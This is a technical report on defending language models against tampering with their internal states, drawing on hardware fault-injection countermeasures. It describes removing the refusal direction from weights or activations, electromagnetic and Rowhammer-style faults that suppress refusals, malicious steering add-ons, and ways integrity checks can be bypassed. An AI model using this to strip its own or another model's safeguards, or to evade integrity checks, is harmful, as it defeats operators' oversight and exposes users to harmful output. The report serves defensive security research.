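# Lessons from Hardware Fault Injection for Defending Language Models Against Tampering with Their Internal States

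## Fault injection, its countermeasures, and the parts of a language model

A fault is a wrong value in a computation or in memory. Many faults are accidental. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the field, cites an electronic voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes after a cosmic ray struck it. Since 4,096 is a power of two, a single flipped bit could explain the whole error. Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to attack or test a device. Chip designers have defended against it since the late 1990s.

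Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now face a related problem. A model converts a user's text into numbers and processes them using billions of other numbers set during training. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests, and the result of that training exists only as numbers. Someone who can change those numbers, in storage or during the calculation, can remove the refusals without changing the prompt.

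A transient fault affects one computation, after which the correct value returns, while a persistent fault lasts until someone reloads the data. Either kind can cause silent corruption, a wrong result that raises no error.

### From accidents to attacks

Engineers first encountered faults as a reliability problem. Liu and colleagues trace the literature to a 1975 paper on cosmic rays in satellites, which recorded four upsets in 17 years of operation. Faults became a security subject in 1997, when a conference paper by Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that a device that makes a mistake while using a secret key can reveal the key through that mistake. The journal version is *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001).

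Their most striking case concerns RSA, a widely used scheme for digital signatures. The signer keeps two large primes, $p$ and $q$, secret and publishes their product $N$. Anyone who can split $N$ into its factors can forge signatures. To sign a message $x$, the device raises it to a secret power $d$ and keeps the remainder after division by $N$. Most implementations do this on smaller numbers, once modulo $p$ and once modulo $q$, and join the two halves with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes signing about four times as fast. Suppose that a fault spoils the half modulo $p$ and leaves the other half alone. The faulty signature $\hat{S}$ then agrees with the correct signature $S$ modulo $q$ and disagrees with it modulo $p$. Their difference is a multiple of $q$ and not of $p$, so

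$$\gcd(S-\hat{S},\,N)=q.$$

A computer finds a greatest common divisor almost instantly, and the attacker can compute the private key from $q$. The attack works regardless of the type or number of errors in the faulty half of the computation. Arjen Lenstra then noticed that the attacker doesn't need the correct signature. Given the message $x$ and the public exponent $e$, a single faulty signature $\hat{S}$ is enough to expose the key, because $\gcd(x-\hat{S}^e,\,N)=q$.

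Boneh and colleagues recommended that the device check every result before releasing it. When an RSA public exponent is small, the device can do this with little computation by verifying its own signature as any recipient would. For larger exponents, they describe a method of Adi Shamir's in which the device carries a small random factor through both halves of the calculation and tests whether the halves agree modulo that factor. This adds negligible computation, but the test does not cover the final step that joins the halves.

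Checking the output does not always reveal a fault. Boneh and colleagues also studied identification protocols, in which a device stores a number, waits for an outside challenge, and then uses the number to answer. If a fault changes the number during the wait, the device calculates correctly from the wrong value, and a check of the calculation passes. Their remedy was to add error-detection bits to the stored data. A design that keeps data between steps therefore needs error-detection bits for that data as well as an output check for the calculation.

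In their paper they called these attacks theoretical and thought that inducing useful faults in a smartcard would probably cost more than it gained. But in *Optical Fault Induction Attacks*, which Liu and colleagues date to 2002, Skorobogatov and Anderson reported setting and clearing individual memory bits in a microcontroller with the help of a $30 second-hand camera flashgun. Rowhammer, which appeared in 2014, flips memory bits using software alone, with no physical access to the machine. Liu and colleagues put the price of present-day equipment at from about $50, for disturbing a chip's power or clock, to more than $50,000 for lasers. They list a Starlink satellite terminal, the Nintendo Switch and cryptocurrency hardware wallets among the products attacked.

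### The families of countermeasure

OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines*, written for an open-source family of security chips, covers all the main types of countermeasure. Redundancy means having more than one way to produce a result, most simply by running a sensitive calculation twice and comparing the outputs. Integrity codes are extra bits, stored or sent with data, that no longer match if the data changes. Sensors measure physical conditions such as voltage and light, and raise an alarm when these leave their normal range. Random delays make the timing of a sensitive operation hard to predict. Finally, a chip needs a safe response to an alarm. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module*, the first OpenTitan silicon can interrupt the processor, wipe its secrets, enter a "virtual scrap" state and reset, in that order.

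These measures differ considerably in overhead. Karaklajić, Schmidt and Verbauwhede, in *Hardware Designer's Guide to Fault Attacks*, estimate that a parallel copy of a circuit adds more than 50% to its area, while repeating the operation on the same circuit halves its throughput. Codes on stored parameters add less than 10% to area and reduce throughput by less than 10%. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) cites laser sensors that add between 3% and 28% to chip area. But a sensor detects only the kind of disturbance it was built for, and Karaklajić and colleagues doubt that such protection lasts, because attackers keep developing new methods. lowRISC, the not-for-profit company that stewards OpenTitan, wrote in 2026 that its countermeasures are typically some form of redundancy, including integrity bits and doubled operations.

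Error-detecting codes need fewer resources than repeating a calculation, but Karaklajić and colleagues write that for data being processed, "static codes are not sufficient". A designer can compute the checksum of a stored parameter in advance because the parameter will not change. An intermediate result has no known correct value to compare with, so the designer must either calculate it again or find some property that every correct result must have. Cryptography offers many such properties. For example, a point on an elliptic curve should still lie on the curve after the calculation, and testing this takes far less computation than a second run. Similarly, an RSA signature must satisfy a public equation. A language model's answer, taken as a whole, has no equation to satisfy, and this is probably the largest difference between the two settings.

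### One request, step by step

Which countermeasures can carry over depends on what data a model holds and how long each kind lasts. It helps to follow one request.

The weights are the numbers fixed by training. A server loads them into memory once, when it starts the model, and uses the same copy for every request. When a prompt arrives, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. According to *DUAL-BLADE* (2026), each layer consists mainly of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result further. The output of one layer is the input of the next. All these intermediate numbers are called activations, or the model's internal or hidden states, and the model computes them anew for each request. After the last layer,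 a final step turns the activations into a score for every possible next token, and the software uses the scores to pick one.

For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and uses the similarities to weight their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so a server keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them. Engineers call these stored keys and values the KV cache, referred to in this report as "stored attention values".

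Generation therefore has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, fills the store and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. At each step, it loads all the stored attention values and adds those of the newest token. The store can become large. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports a store of about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, so an input of 100,000 tokens would take up about 50 gigabytes.

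A model's weights are the same for every user, so a defender can compute a digest of them, a short fingerprint of the data, before the model goes into service. Recomputing the digest later and comparing it with the trusted original is an integrity check, and it works for the same reason that a checksum works on a chip's stored parameters. The check is especially useful because a fault in a weight persists and affects every request until the server reloads the file. Activations depend on the prompt, so no reference exists in advance, and a defender must instead use redundancy or test whether the values look normal.

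Stored attention values fall between weights and activations. *Sangam* (2025) describes them as unique to each layer and each request, which makes them like activations. But they should not change once written, so they also resemble weights, though they are kept for less time. Systems are now keeping them for longer. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes systems that reuse the values from earlier turns of a session, so that only the new text needs processing. With prefix caching, which *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains, a server also keeps the values of text that recurs in many requests, such as the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model.

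A transient fault in an activation can have a lasting effect, because later layers may compute keys and values from the wrong number, and every later token will use them. If the affected text is a shared prefix, other requests may use them too. A defender who attaches a code to the stored keys and values when they are written could detect later changes, but not errors that were already present. The identification protocols of 1997 had much the same problem, because the device calculated correctly from a bad stored number.

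### Steering and the refusal direction

The faults in the cosmic-ray literature are random, and most random changes to a model's numbers have nothing to do with safety. A deliberate change can be far more specific. One example is steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The activations at a given layer and token form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with that many dimensions. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations moves the point in a fixed direction, and some directions correspond to recognisable features of behaviour. Researchers steer models to study them, but an attacker with access to the running computation could do it too.

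The direction of most concern here is the refusal direction, on which a model's refusal of harmful requests largely depends. The usual estimate of it is a difference in means. Take a set $H$ of harmful prompts that the model refuses and a set $B$ of benign prompts that it answers, and write $h_{\ell}^{t}(x)$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ when the prompt is $x$. Then

$$\mathbf{r}_{\ell,t}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h_{\ell}^{t}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h_{\ell}^{t}(x).$$

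This method averages the activations over each set of prompts and subtracts one average from the other. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to single prompts, such as their topic and phrasing, so the result mostly reflects the difference between the two sets.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, tested how much refusal depends on this one vector. When the researchers removed the activations' component along it, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. The models also refused harmless requests when the researchers added the vector. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

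*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still extracts its refusal directions by difference in means, but later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to those for refusals in which the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. The different kinds also shared a common core, and removing a direction left several components of refusal in place.

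*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In the paper's own experiment, the researchers took 13 cases in which a model refused one form of a statement but not two reworded forms, and isolated an internal difference that remained between the forms. Restoring that difference brought the refusal back in 12 of the 13 cases. This shows that the difference can cause refusal, but provides little evidence of how often it does, because the cases were few and selected for the mismatch.

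Removing one refusal direction can weaken refusal even in a model that has several. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed a single difference-in-means direction from four models and tested them on 200 harmful prompts. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack, rose sharply in all four. Six jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, all weakened the activations' alignment with the same direction, by as much as 83%. The jailbreak measurements are correlations, but the removal experiment is direct evidence that refusal depends on this direction. This fits with the finding that other components remain, but in these models they do not take over when the main one is gone.

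This makes the refusal direction a single point of failure, a part whose loss alone defeats the whole function. Without it, the model can keep all its knowledge and fluency and still answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In safety engineering terms, the model fails open, because a partial failure lets the request through, whereas a system that fails closed denies it. OpenTitan's guidelines warn chip designers that if many separate checks feed one final yes-or-no bit, attackers will target that bit. Liu and colleagues show a small repair for this problem in a program that verifies a PIN. Instead of 1 and 0, the repaired version returns two codes that differ in every bit, so no single flip turns a rejection into an acceptance. A chip designer can write down such a rule, but refusal in a language model comes out of training, and no one specified how many parts it should have or what should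 happen when one fails. Coalson and Hong have since trained models to keep refusing after the loss of a direction, however.

Some hardware countermeasures transfer to models more directly than others. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), which concerns neural networks on small devices, lists detection circuits, error correction and repeated computation, all of which carry over from cryptographic chips with little change. The closest published counterparts to random delays randomise the numbers in the calculation instead of its timing. One starts the running sum in softmax, a step that turns scores into proportions, from a random value. Another computes an operation on randomised versions of its input and combines the results, which works only for operations with a suitable mathematical structure.

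| Hardware countermeasure | Closest counterpart for a language model | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a result before release | A second model that examines the answer | The finished text |
| Running an operation twice and comparing | Repeating critical operations of the network and comparing | Activations |
| Spreading a sensitive decision over several parts | Several independent refusal directions, as in Coalson and Hong's training method | Refusal itself |
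| Checksums on stored parameters | Integrity check against a trusted digest | Weights |
| Error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that let memory repair or report a few flipped bits | The same codes, in the memory that holds the model | Weights, and stored attention values after writing |
| Sensors for voltage, light or timing | Detectors of abnormal internal states | Activations |
| Random delays | Randomised computation | Single operations such as softmax |
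| Safe response to an alarm | Denying the request when a check fails | The whole request |

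## Working out what the attacker can reach

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can access and what they want. Defenders need one before they choose a defence, because a check that stops one attacker can be useless against another. RAND, an American research institute, argued in a report on securing model weights that AI developers and policymakers need a shared language for threat models. RAND was concerned with the theft and misuse of models, but people who discuss tampering also misunderstand one another when they have different attackers in mind.

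A tampering attack can reach up to four things: the stored weights (the file on disk), the loaded weights (the copy in memory), the activations, and the checking code (any program that tests the other three). An attacker who reaches the loaded weights and activations can probably also reach the cached attention values, which usually share the same memory.

A useful threat model also covers how long the effect lasts, which protections the defender assumes are in place, and what the attacker is trying to achieve. Making a model produce nonsense is much easier than making it answer harmful requests fluently, so evidence that an attacker can do the first does not show that they can do the second.

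### A person who holds the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads them can edit the file, the loaded copy and the activations, and can choose the software that runs the model. They can remove the refusal direction from the activations during every request, or remove it permanently by editing the weights. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the permanent edit, commonly known as abliteration, requires no retraining. Anyone who copies the edited file gets a model with weakened refusals.

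Models of this kind are already in circulation. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, officials from the US Department of Homeland Security showed lawmakers several American and foreign models without their safeguards. Representative Gabe Evans told Politico afterwards that such models had answered questions like how to make a nuclear bomb. His account gives little evidence of whether the answers were accurate.

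### Another tenant on the same GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. Cloud services often run the work of several customers, or tenants, on one GPU, and iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* reports that their data can sit in the same memory bank. A tenant has no permission to change another tenant's data. However, the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that GPUHammer, a version of the Rowhammer attack for GPUs, causes errors in memory that the attacker has not directly accessed.

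The attacker can therefore reach the loaded weights, and may be able to reach activations in the same memory. *GPUHammer Vulnerability*, by Eclypsium, a company that sells hardware and firmware security, reports a fall in a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. This shows that sabotage is possible, but not that a tenant could remove a model's refusals and leave the rest of it working.

The stored file and any checking code on the host, the computer that contains the GPU, should be out of the tenant's reach, but that depends on how the operator has configured the machine. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two research teams that independently used flipped bits in GPU memory to take full control of the host. The attack worked only with the IOMMU off, which is the default. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU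 may access. An operator who leaves it off should assume that a hostile tenant could take over the whole server, including the checks.

If the attack stays within GPU memory, reloading the model removes the damage.

### Physical access to a device

Robots and other machines increasingly run models on their own chips, where an owner, a technician or an intruder can reach the hardware. Horvath and colleagues studied an attacker with this kind of access and used electromagnetic pulses to remove refusals from small language models. They described their threat model in unusual detail.

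The researchers assume an attacker who can open the device and disturb its electronics but cannot log in or run software on it. The attacker sends harmful requests through the normal user input and can repeat a request or reset the device. The main experiments used laboratory equipment. A set-up costing less than $1,000 also caused faults on the smaller of the two boards, but the researchers did not use it for the refusal experiments.

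Horvath and colleagues assume a well-protected device. It starts only authenticated software, protects the weights on disk against changes and has no open debugging connection. It encrypts its memory but does not check whether the contents have changed. Without these protections, an attacker could install an altered model and would not need fault injection. They also assume, in the attacker's favour, that no separate filter examines the requests or the answers. They argue that a small device may not have the computing power for a filter, and that an attacker could fault a filter on the same hardware in the same way, though they did not test the second claim.

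The attacker succeeds if the model complies with a request it would normally refuse, while the device keeps running and the text stays coherent. Horvath and colleagues tested two models with about a billion weights each, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B, on two Nvidia boards made for robots and similar machines. They used the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had two other language models judge the answers.

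In one group of experiments the faults were transient and struck while the model was handling a request. With up to 50 attempts per prompt on the smaller board, Llama gave specific, usable harmful content for 97 of the 100 prompts and Gemma for 53. On the larger board the figures were 34 and 40. These figures count a prompt as soon as one attempt works. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

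$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $n=50$, the results correspond to a $p$ of between about 1% and 7%. The conversion is rough because some prompts are surely harder than others, but it suggests that most attempts failed. With 15 attempts, the smaller board produced harmful content for about 40 prompts with either model.

The other experiments produced persistent faults, which struck while the larger board was loading the weights. In the most damaging case for Llama, a single pulse cut refusals from 98 of the 100 prompts to between 23 and 35, depending on the run. In the most damaging case for Gemma, refusals fell from 93 to 47. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by about one point for Llama and did not change for Gemma, so ordinary use might not have revealed the damage. Llama gave usable harmful content for 32 to 38 prompts and Gemma for 50, and the remaining non-refusals were vague, evasive or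 garbled. The second judge counted somewhat more refusals from the damaged Llama, between 34 and 45.

The file on disk never changed. Horvath and colleagues point out that Ollama and vLLM, two widely used serving programs, do not check weights after loading them into memory, so neither would detect this kind of fault.

These results have several limits. The two models tested have a billion weights each, far fewer than the leading chatbots, so they can't show how a larger model would respond. The boards were developer kits used in place of locked-down products, and the researchers used their own access to the boards to run and measure the trials. They could also study open copies of both models beforehand, which an attacker could not do if the weights were secret, and they did not test that case. They also report a narrow margin between a fault that removes refusal and one that crashes the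 device or ruins the text.

In this threat model, the attacker can reach the loaded weights and activations but is assumed unable to reach the stored file. The attacker also cannot rewrite checking code that runs on the same chip, but a well-placed fault might make that code skip a step or return the wrong result, as has long happened with security checks on smartcards and microcontrollers.

### Control of the serving software or an add-on

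Serving software loads the weights, accepts requests and runs the model. An attacker who controls it can change the loaded weights and activations without disturbing the hardware. They can also switch off any check that runs inside the same program, and can change the stored weight file if the software has write access to it.

Eclypsium produced the best-publicised demonstration of this position, which CNN reported in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names Nvidia as a partner in the demonstration. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two examples. In one, the researchers altered a model's weights remotely and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium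 said the attack takes less than a minute and found that users would notice nothing.

This attacker resembles a software intruder more than a person with a pulse generator, despite the word "hardware" in CNN's headline. According to Geller's summary of the report in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), a running model depends on layers of software, firmware (the low-level code built into components) and devices, any of which could alter it. The host is the easiest target. Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the underlying weakness an "integrity gap" between the model that an operator verified and the one now producing answers. An operator can check the file correctly at start-up and still serve an altered model a minute later.

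Nvidia replied, according to 何, that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because Eclypsium's attack requires a component with enough privilege to change the model's memory, and the protections Nvidia describes limit which components have it. The demonstration is good evidence of what a privileged intruder can do, but not of how likely an intrusion is. Eclypsium sells products against this threat, though two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

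The attack may also come from a small piece of the serving software. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupt its answers. They say that security tools focused on the main processor miss such changes. Their employer, Stealthium, sells a detector for them, but the basic claim is plausible because the module runs inside a program that already has legitimate access to the weights.

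Steering add-ons, which are ready-made files for steering a model that people share on public platforms, carry a similar risk. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source libraries and platforms that support these add-ons. They found no digital signatures or digests to show that a file was the one its author had published. The add-ons could read and change the activations at any layer, and nothing monitored what they did. This is a supply-chain risk, meaning that the harm comes from a component the operator chose to install.

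Yan and colleagues then built a malicious add-on that strengthened refusals, as advertised, but also steered shopping advice towards chosen brands. In tests on five models, the manipulation succeeded in up to 97.8% of cases, though their own runtime defence reduced that rate by 80%. An operator who tested the add-on only on harmful requests would have concluded that it worked well. Although this add-on did not weaken refusals, the researchers cite earlier work in which tampered examples produced a steering vector that acted against refusal.

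The add-on never changed the weights, so comparing them with a trusted digest would not have detected it. An add-on may be able to alter only activations, but some common file formats can also run code when the software loads them, and an add-on in one of those formats could reach everything the loading program can. In both cases the effect lasts as long as the operator keeps using the add-on, and it may return after every restart.

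### Faults with no attacker

Cosmic rays and failing memory can alter any of the four parts, including the checking code, but these faults are not targeted. An attacker who changes a weight may also change the digest that would reveal it, whereas two unrelated accidents are extremely unlikely to alter the weight and digest so that they still match. A check that an intruder could easily disable can therefore still work well against accidents.

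An accidental fault lasts as long as a deliberate one in the same place. If the fault is in the stored file, reloading the file brings it back, so the operator needs a clean copy.

### The five positions compared

The entries below assume that the operator has set up the ordinary protections, such as access permissions and the IOMMU.

| Position | Stored weights | Loaded weights | Activations | Checking code | How long the effect lasts |
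|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanently, in every copy of an edited file |
| Another tenant on the same GPU | No | Yes | Possibly | No, unless the tenant gains control of the host | Until the server reloads the weights |
| Physical access to a locked-down device | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if it runs on the same chip | One request, or until a reload or reset |
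| Control of the serving software | If the software may write to the file | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it runs under the same control | Until the operator removes the intruder and restores the model |
| Steering add-on that can alter only activations | No | No | Yes | No | As long as the add-on stays in use |
| Accidental fault | Yes, at random | Yes, at random | Yes, at random | Yes, at random | From one computation to as long as a damaged file stays in use |

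The fourth position takes up two rows because a limited add-on can reach much less than the software around it. A weight check misses tampering by such an add-on because it examines the wrong data, even though the check itself works correctly. An intruder who controls the serving software can alter the check, so it may fail even when it examines the right data.

### Why a check needs a root of trust

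The root of trust is the component that a check relies on and the attacker cannot alter. The argument for why a check needs one, and what that implies for open weights, has five steps.

1. An integrity check needs a correct reference, code that makes the comparison honestly, and something that acts on the result.
2. An attacker who can alter any of these can make a changed model pass, or make the alarm have no effect.
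3. A check therefore protects against a given attacker only if all of them rest on a root of trust outside that attacker's reach.
4. A person who holds open weights controls the whole machine that runs them, including the software, the reference and the response to an alarm.
5. No check that runs alongside the model can therefore protect against that person.

Someone who has the weights rarely needs to defeat a check, because they can run the model in a program without one.

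The fourth step is the most open to dispute. A developer could build the check into a chip that refuses to run altered weights, but this works only if the weights never leave approved hardware in readable form, because someone with a readable copy can move it to a different chip. If the weights never leave in readable form, the user does not hold them in the sense meant here. The security company OPAQUE has proposed a standard of this type. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips, so it shows how the scheme should work but does not test its security on actual hardware.

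This conclusion applies only to checks. Training that makes refusal harder to remove changes the weights, so its effects carry over to any copy of them, and it needs a separate assessment.

For the other attackers, the third step leaves the defender with practical work, because a root of trust is an assumption about what someone cannot do, and that assumption can be false. Before the attacks that Schneier described, an operator might reasonably have trusted a checker on the host to monitor a shared GPU, but with the IOMMU off, the tenant could already reach that checker. Horvath and colleagues likewise assume that their device starts only authenticated software, but acknowledge that fault injection has defeated this protection on other platforms.

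### Where runtime checks still matter

Horvath and colleagues accept that open weights limit the relevance of their attack, because anyone who wants harmful text from Llama 3.2 1B can run an edited copy at home and has no reason to disturb a chip. They argue that fault injection matters when the weights are secret and when the model controls a device.

If the weights are secret, the attacker has no copy to edit and must attack the one that the developer or operator is running. A check on that copy can rely on something the attacker does not control. Anthropic has published a white paper on confidential inference, which uses trusted hardware to protect users' data, the model's weights or both. But keeping weights secret does not by itself reveal tampering. The boards in the FATCAT experiments encrypted their memory and still ran on corrupted weights.

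When a model controls a device, it matters little whether the weights are public, because editing a copy on a laptop cannot move a robot in a factory. The person at risk may also be an operator who never agreed to any change. Horvath and colleagues tested fault injection on a robot arm controlled by SmolVLA, a small open-source model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The attacker did not need to send the model a request. Some transient faults made the arm lunge, but it returned to normal within about two seconds. Persistent faults, introduced as the robot started, could make it dangerous until someone shut it down.

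The researchers disturbed the start-up process 163 times and corrupted the weights in 17% of those attempts. In 59% of the corrupted cases, the model produced invalid numbers, and the robot's standard software stops when it detects these. In another 33%, the model produced large, erratic movements whose values were valid, so the software did not detect them. Since the attacker had no control over the robot's software, a check of the loaded weights could have caught these cases before the arm moved, as long as the pulses did not also disturb the check.

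## Checking that the weights are unchanged

An operator knows the correct weights in advance, so it can check them on disk and again as the server loads them. The hardware can then give outsiders evidence of what the server loaded, and the server can keep checking the copy in memory while the model runs. No check can detect a change made after that check finishes.

### Checksums, hashes, keyed hashes and signatures

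Most of these checks compute a short value from the weights and compare it with a trusted value. The method used to compute the short value determines who can change the weights without failing the check.

A plain checksum, such as the sum of all the weights, is fast and catches most accidental changes, but someone who knows the formula can alter the weights without changing the checksum. For example, if one weight goes up by 128 and another goes down by 128, the sum stays the same. Cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs), the stronger checksums common in networks and disks, have the same weakness because they use no secret.

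A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, produces a digest of fixed length. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists the properties that make such a hash secure, including that it is very hard to find two inputs with the same digest. An attacker therefore can't alter the weights and keep the old digest. But anyone can compute the digest of the altered weights, so a hash protects the weights only if the attacker can't replace the old digest with the new one.

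A keyed hash, or message authentication code, is computed with a secret key. An attacker without the key can't compute the right value for altered weights, so the operator can safely store the value next to the weights. The attacker could still restore an old block of weights along with its old value, or swap two blocks and their values. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by tying each value to the position and version of its block.

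A digital signature uses two keys. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

| Method | Attacker can change only the weights | Attacker can also change the reference | Attacker controls the checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checksum | Can pass, with changes that cancel out | Can pass | Can pass |
| Hash | Cannot pass | Can pass | Can pass |
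| Keyed hash | Cannot pass | Cannot pass without the key, except by replaying old data | Can pass |
| Signature | Cannot pass | Cannot pass without the private key, except by replaying old data | Can pass |

### The file on disk

Some publishers already sign their models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher lists every file in the model with its digest and signs the list. The recipient verifies the signature and recomputes the digests. Nvidia signs model versions in this format, so one signature covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).

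A recipient also has to check whose signature it is, since anyone can sign an altered model with their own key. IBM tells users of its Granite models to confirm that the signature belongs to a named IBM identity. Google (2025) recommends signing through Sigstore, which records signatures in a log, partly because it stops an attacker from showing different users different versions of a model.

*BadEngram* (2026), a study of hidden malicious behaviour in models with an added memory component, shows why the list has to be complete. The researchers altered six blocks of weights in a production model, and their verifier rejected the model and identified exactly those six. The attack left the memory table unchanged, so checking only the table would have missed it. The paper also lists what a signature can't detect: a model that was malicious when the publisher signed it, a compromise of the signing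 process, and any change after verification.

### The moment of loading

Checking the file once, after download, does not protect it from later tampering by someone inside the organisation. Gan and Ghodsi give the example of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, and argue that a server should ideally verify a model before every use. The main obstacle is speed. They report that a CPU needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, because an ordinary hash processes the data in sequence.

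The Sentry system hashes the weights on the GPU instead. It can use a Merkle tree, dividing the data into blocks, hashing them in parallel, and then hashing the digests in pairs until one remains. The reported speed-up for models is up to 269 times over a CPU baseline.

If the CPU verifies the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker can alter them between the check and their use. Moving the check to the GPU also shortens that interval. Sentry hashes the copy in GPU memory, though Gan and Ghodsi claim only to detect tampering that happened before loading.

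Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose something similar and estimate that a CPU can need several minutes to hash 100 GB. They give no measured timings for their own design. Their example code hashes the model file and then reads it from disk again to load it, so an attacker who replaced the file between the two reads would escape the check.

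The copy in memory may also legitimately differ from the file. Some loaders convert the weights to a smaller number format, which changes every digest, so the operator needs a new reference digest for the converted copy. Taking it from the server's own memory is risky. In the persistent-fault experiments of Horvath and colleagues, the pulse struck during loading, so the damaged weights would have passed a check against a digest taken afterwards. It is safer to compute the reference from a separate, clean conversion.

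### Attestation of what was loaded

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't inspect the server's memory, but attestation gives them some evidence about what the server loaded. A protected part of the hardware measures this, usually by computing a digest, and signs the result with a key that ordinary software on the server can't read. The customer compares the signed digest with the one they expect.

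Spoczynski and Melara base their design on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, which isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the server, and on a planned extension that would bring the GPU under the same protection. Their October 2025 comparison of present and future hardware lists attestation and tamper-proof verification only under future hardware. They therefore describe how attestation of weights could work without demonstrating it. They also acknowledge that altered firmware might report false measurements.

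Attestation moves the root of trust into the hardware, which improves protection against an intruder who controls the serving software. However, the signed statement covers the weights only as they were when measured.

### The cost of checking again

To find later changes, the server has to keep checking the copy in memory. Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, which occupies 70 GB. Suppose the GPU memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, slightly more than the 3 terabytes that Spoczynski and Melara give for high-end GPUs. Reading every weight once takes

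$$\frac{70\ \text{GB}}{3{,}350\ \text{GB/s}}\approx 21\ \text{ms}.$$

If the model uses all its weights for each token, it already reads them once per step, so a separate full check at every step would roughly double the memory traffic. Checking 1% of the weights per step adds only about 0.2 ms and covers the whole model in 100 steps, or about two seconds of generation. A lasting change in one place is equally likely to be anywhere in the checking order, so the server finds it after about 50 steps on average and 100 at most.

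These times include only reading the weights. Computing a strong hash takes additional work, and could easily take longer than the reading. Storage is less of a problem. The server needs a separate digest for each 1% of the model, but 100 SHA-256 digests fit in 3.2 kilobytes.

Fifty steps produce about 50 tokens, or two or three sentences, which a user may have read by the time the check finds the change. The server usually finds damage sooner if it is in several places. If an attacker altered 20 weights at random, the server would reach one of them after about five steps on average.

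### Everything slowly, or selected layers often

Horvath and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the overhead of checking. A server could compare the whole model with trusted digests at set intervals or when the server is idle. It could instead focus on the parts that matter most for refusal and check those more often.

If the selected parts make up 1% of the 70-billion-weight model, the server could check all of them at every step in the same 0.2 ms. It would find a lasting change in those parts almost at once, but would miss any change elsewhere. The slow check of the whole model eventually finds any lasting change, but because it covers only 1% of the weights at each step, it has only a 1% chance of catching a fault that lasts for a single step.

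Checking only selected layers makes sense if we know where harmful changes can occur, and the evidence on this is not encouraging. Horvath and colleagues suggest frequently checking certain blocks of weights in the feed-forward networks. But in their robot experiments, faults in two other kinds of block also made the arm's planned movements erratic.

Liu, Yin and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers in an earlier study, *NeuroPots* (2023). They simulated three attacks on a small network, each with different sample data, and no layer received a flipped bit in all three. A defender could instead monitor randomly chosen neurons, the units that make up the network's layers, but had to monitor at least half of them to detect more than 90% of attacks. This made each run 2.6 times as long.

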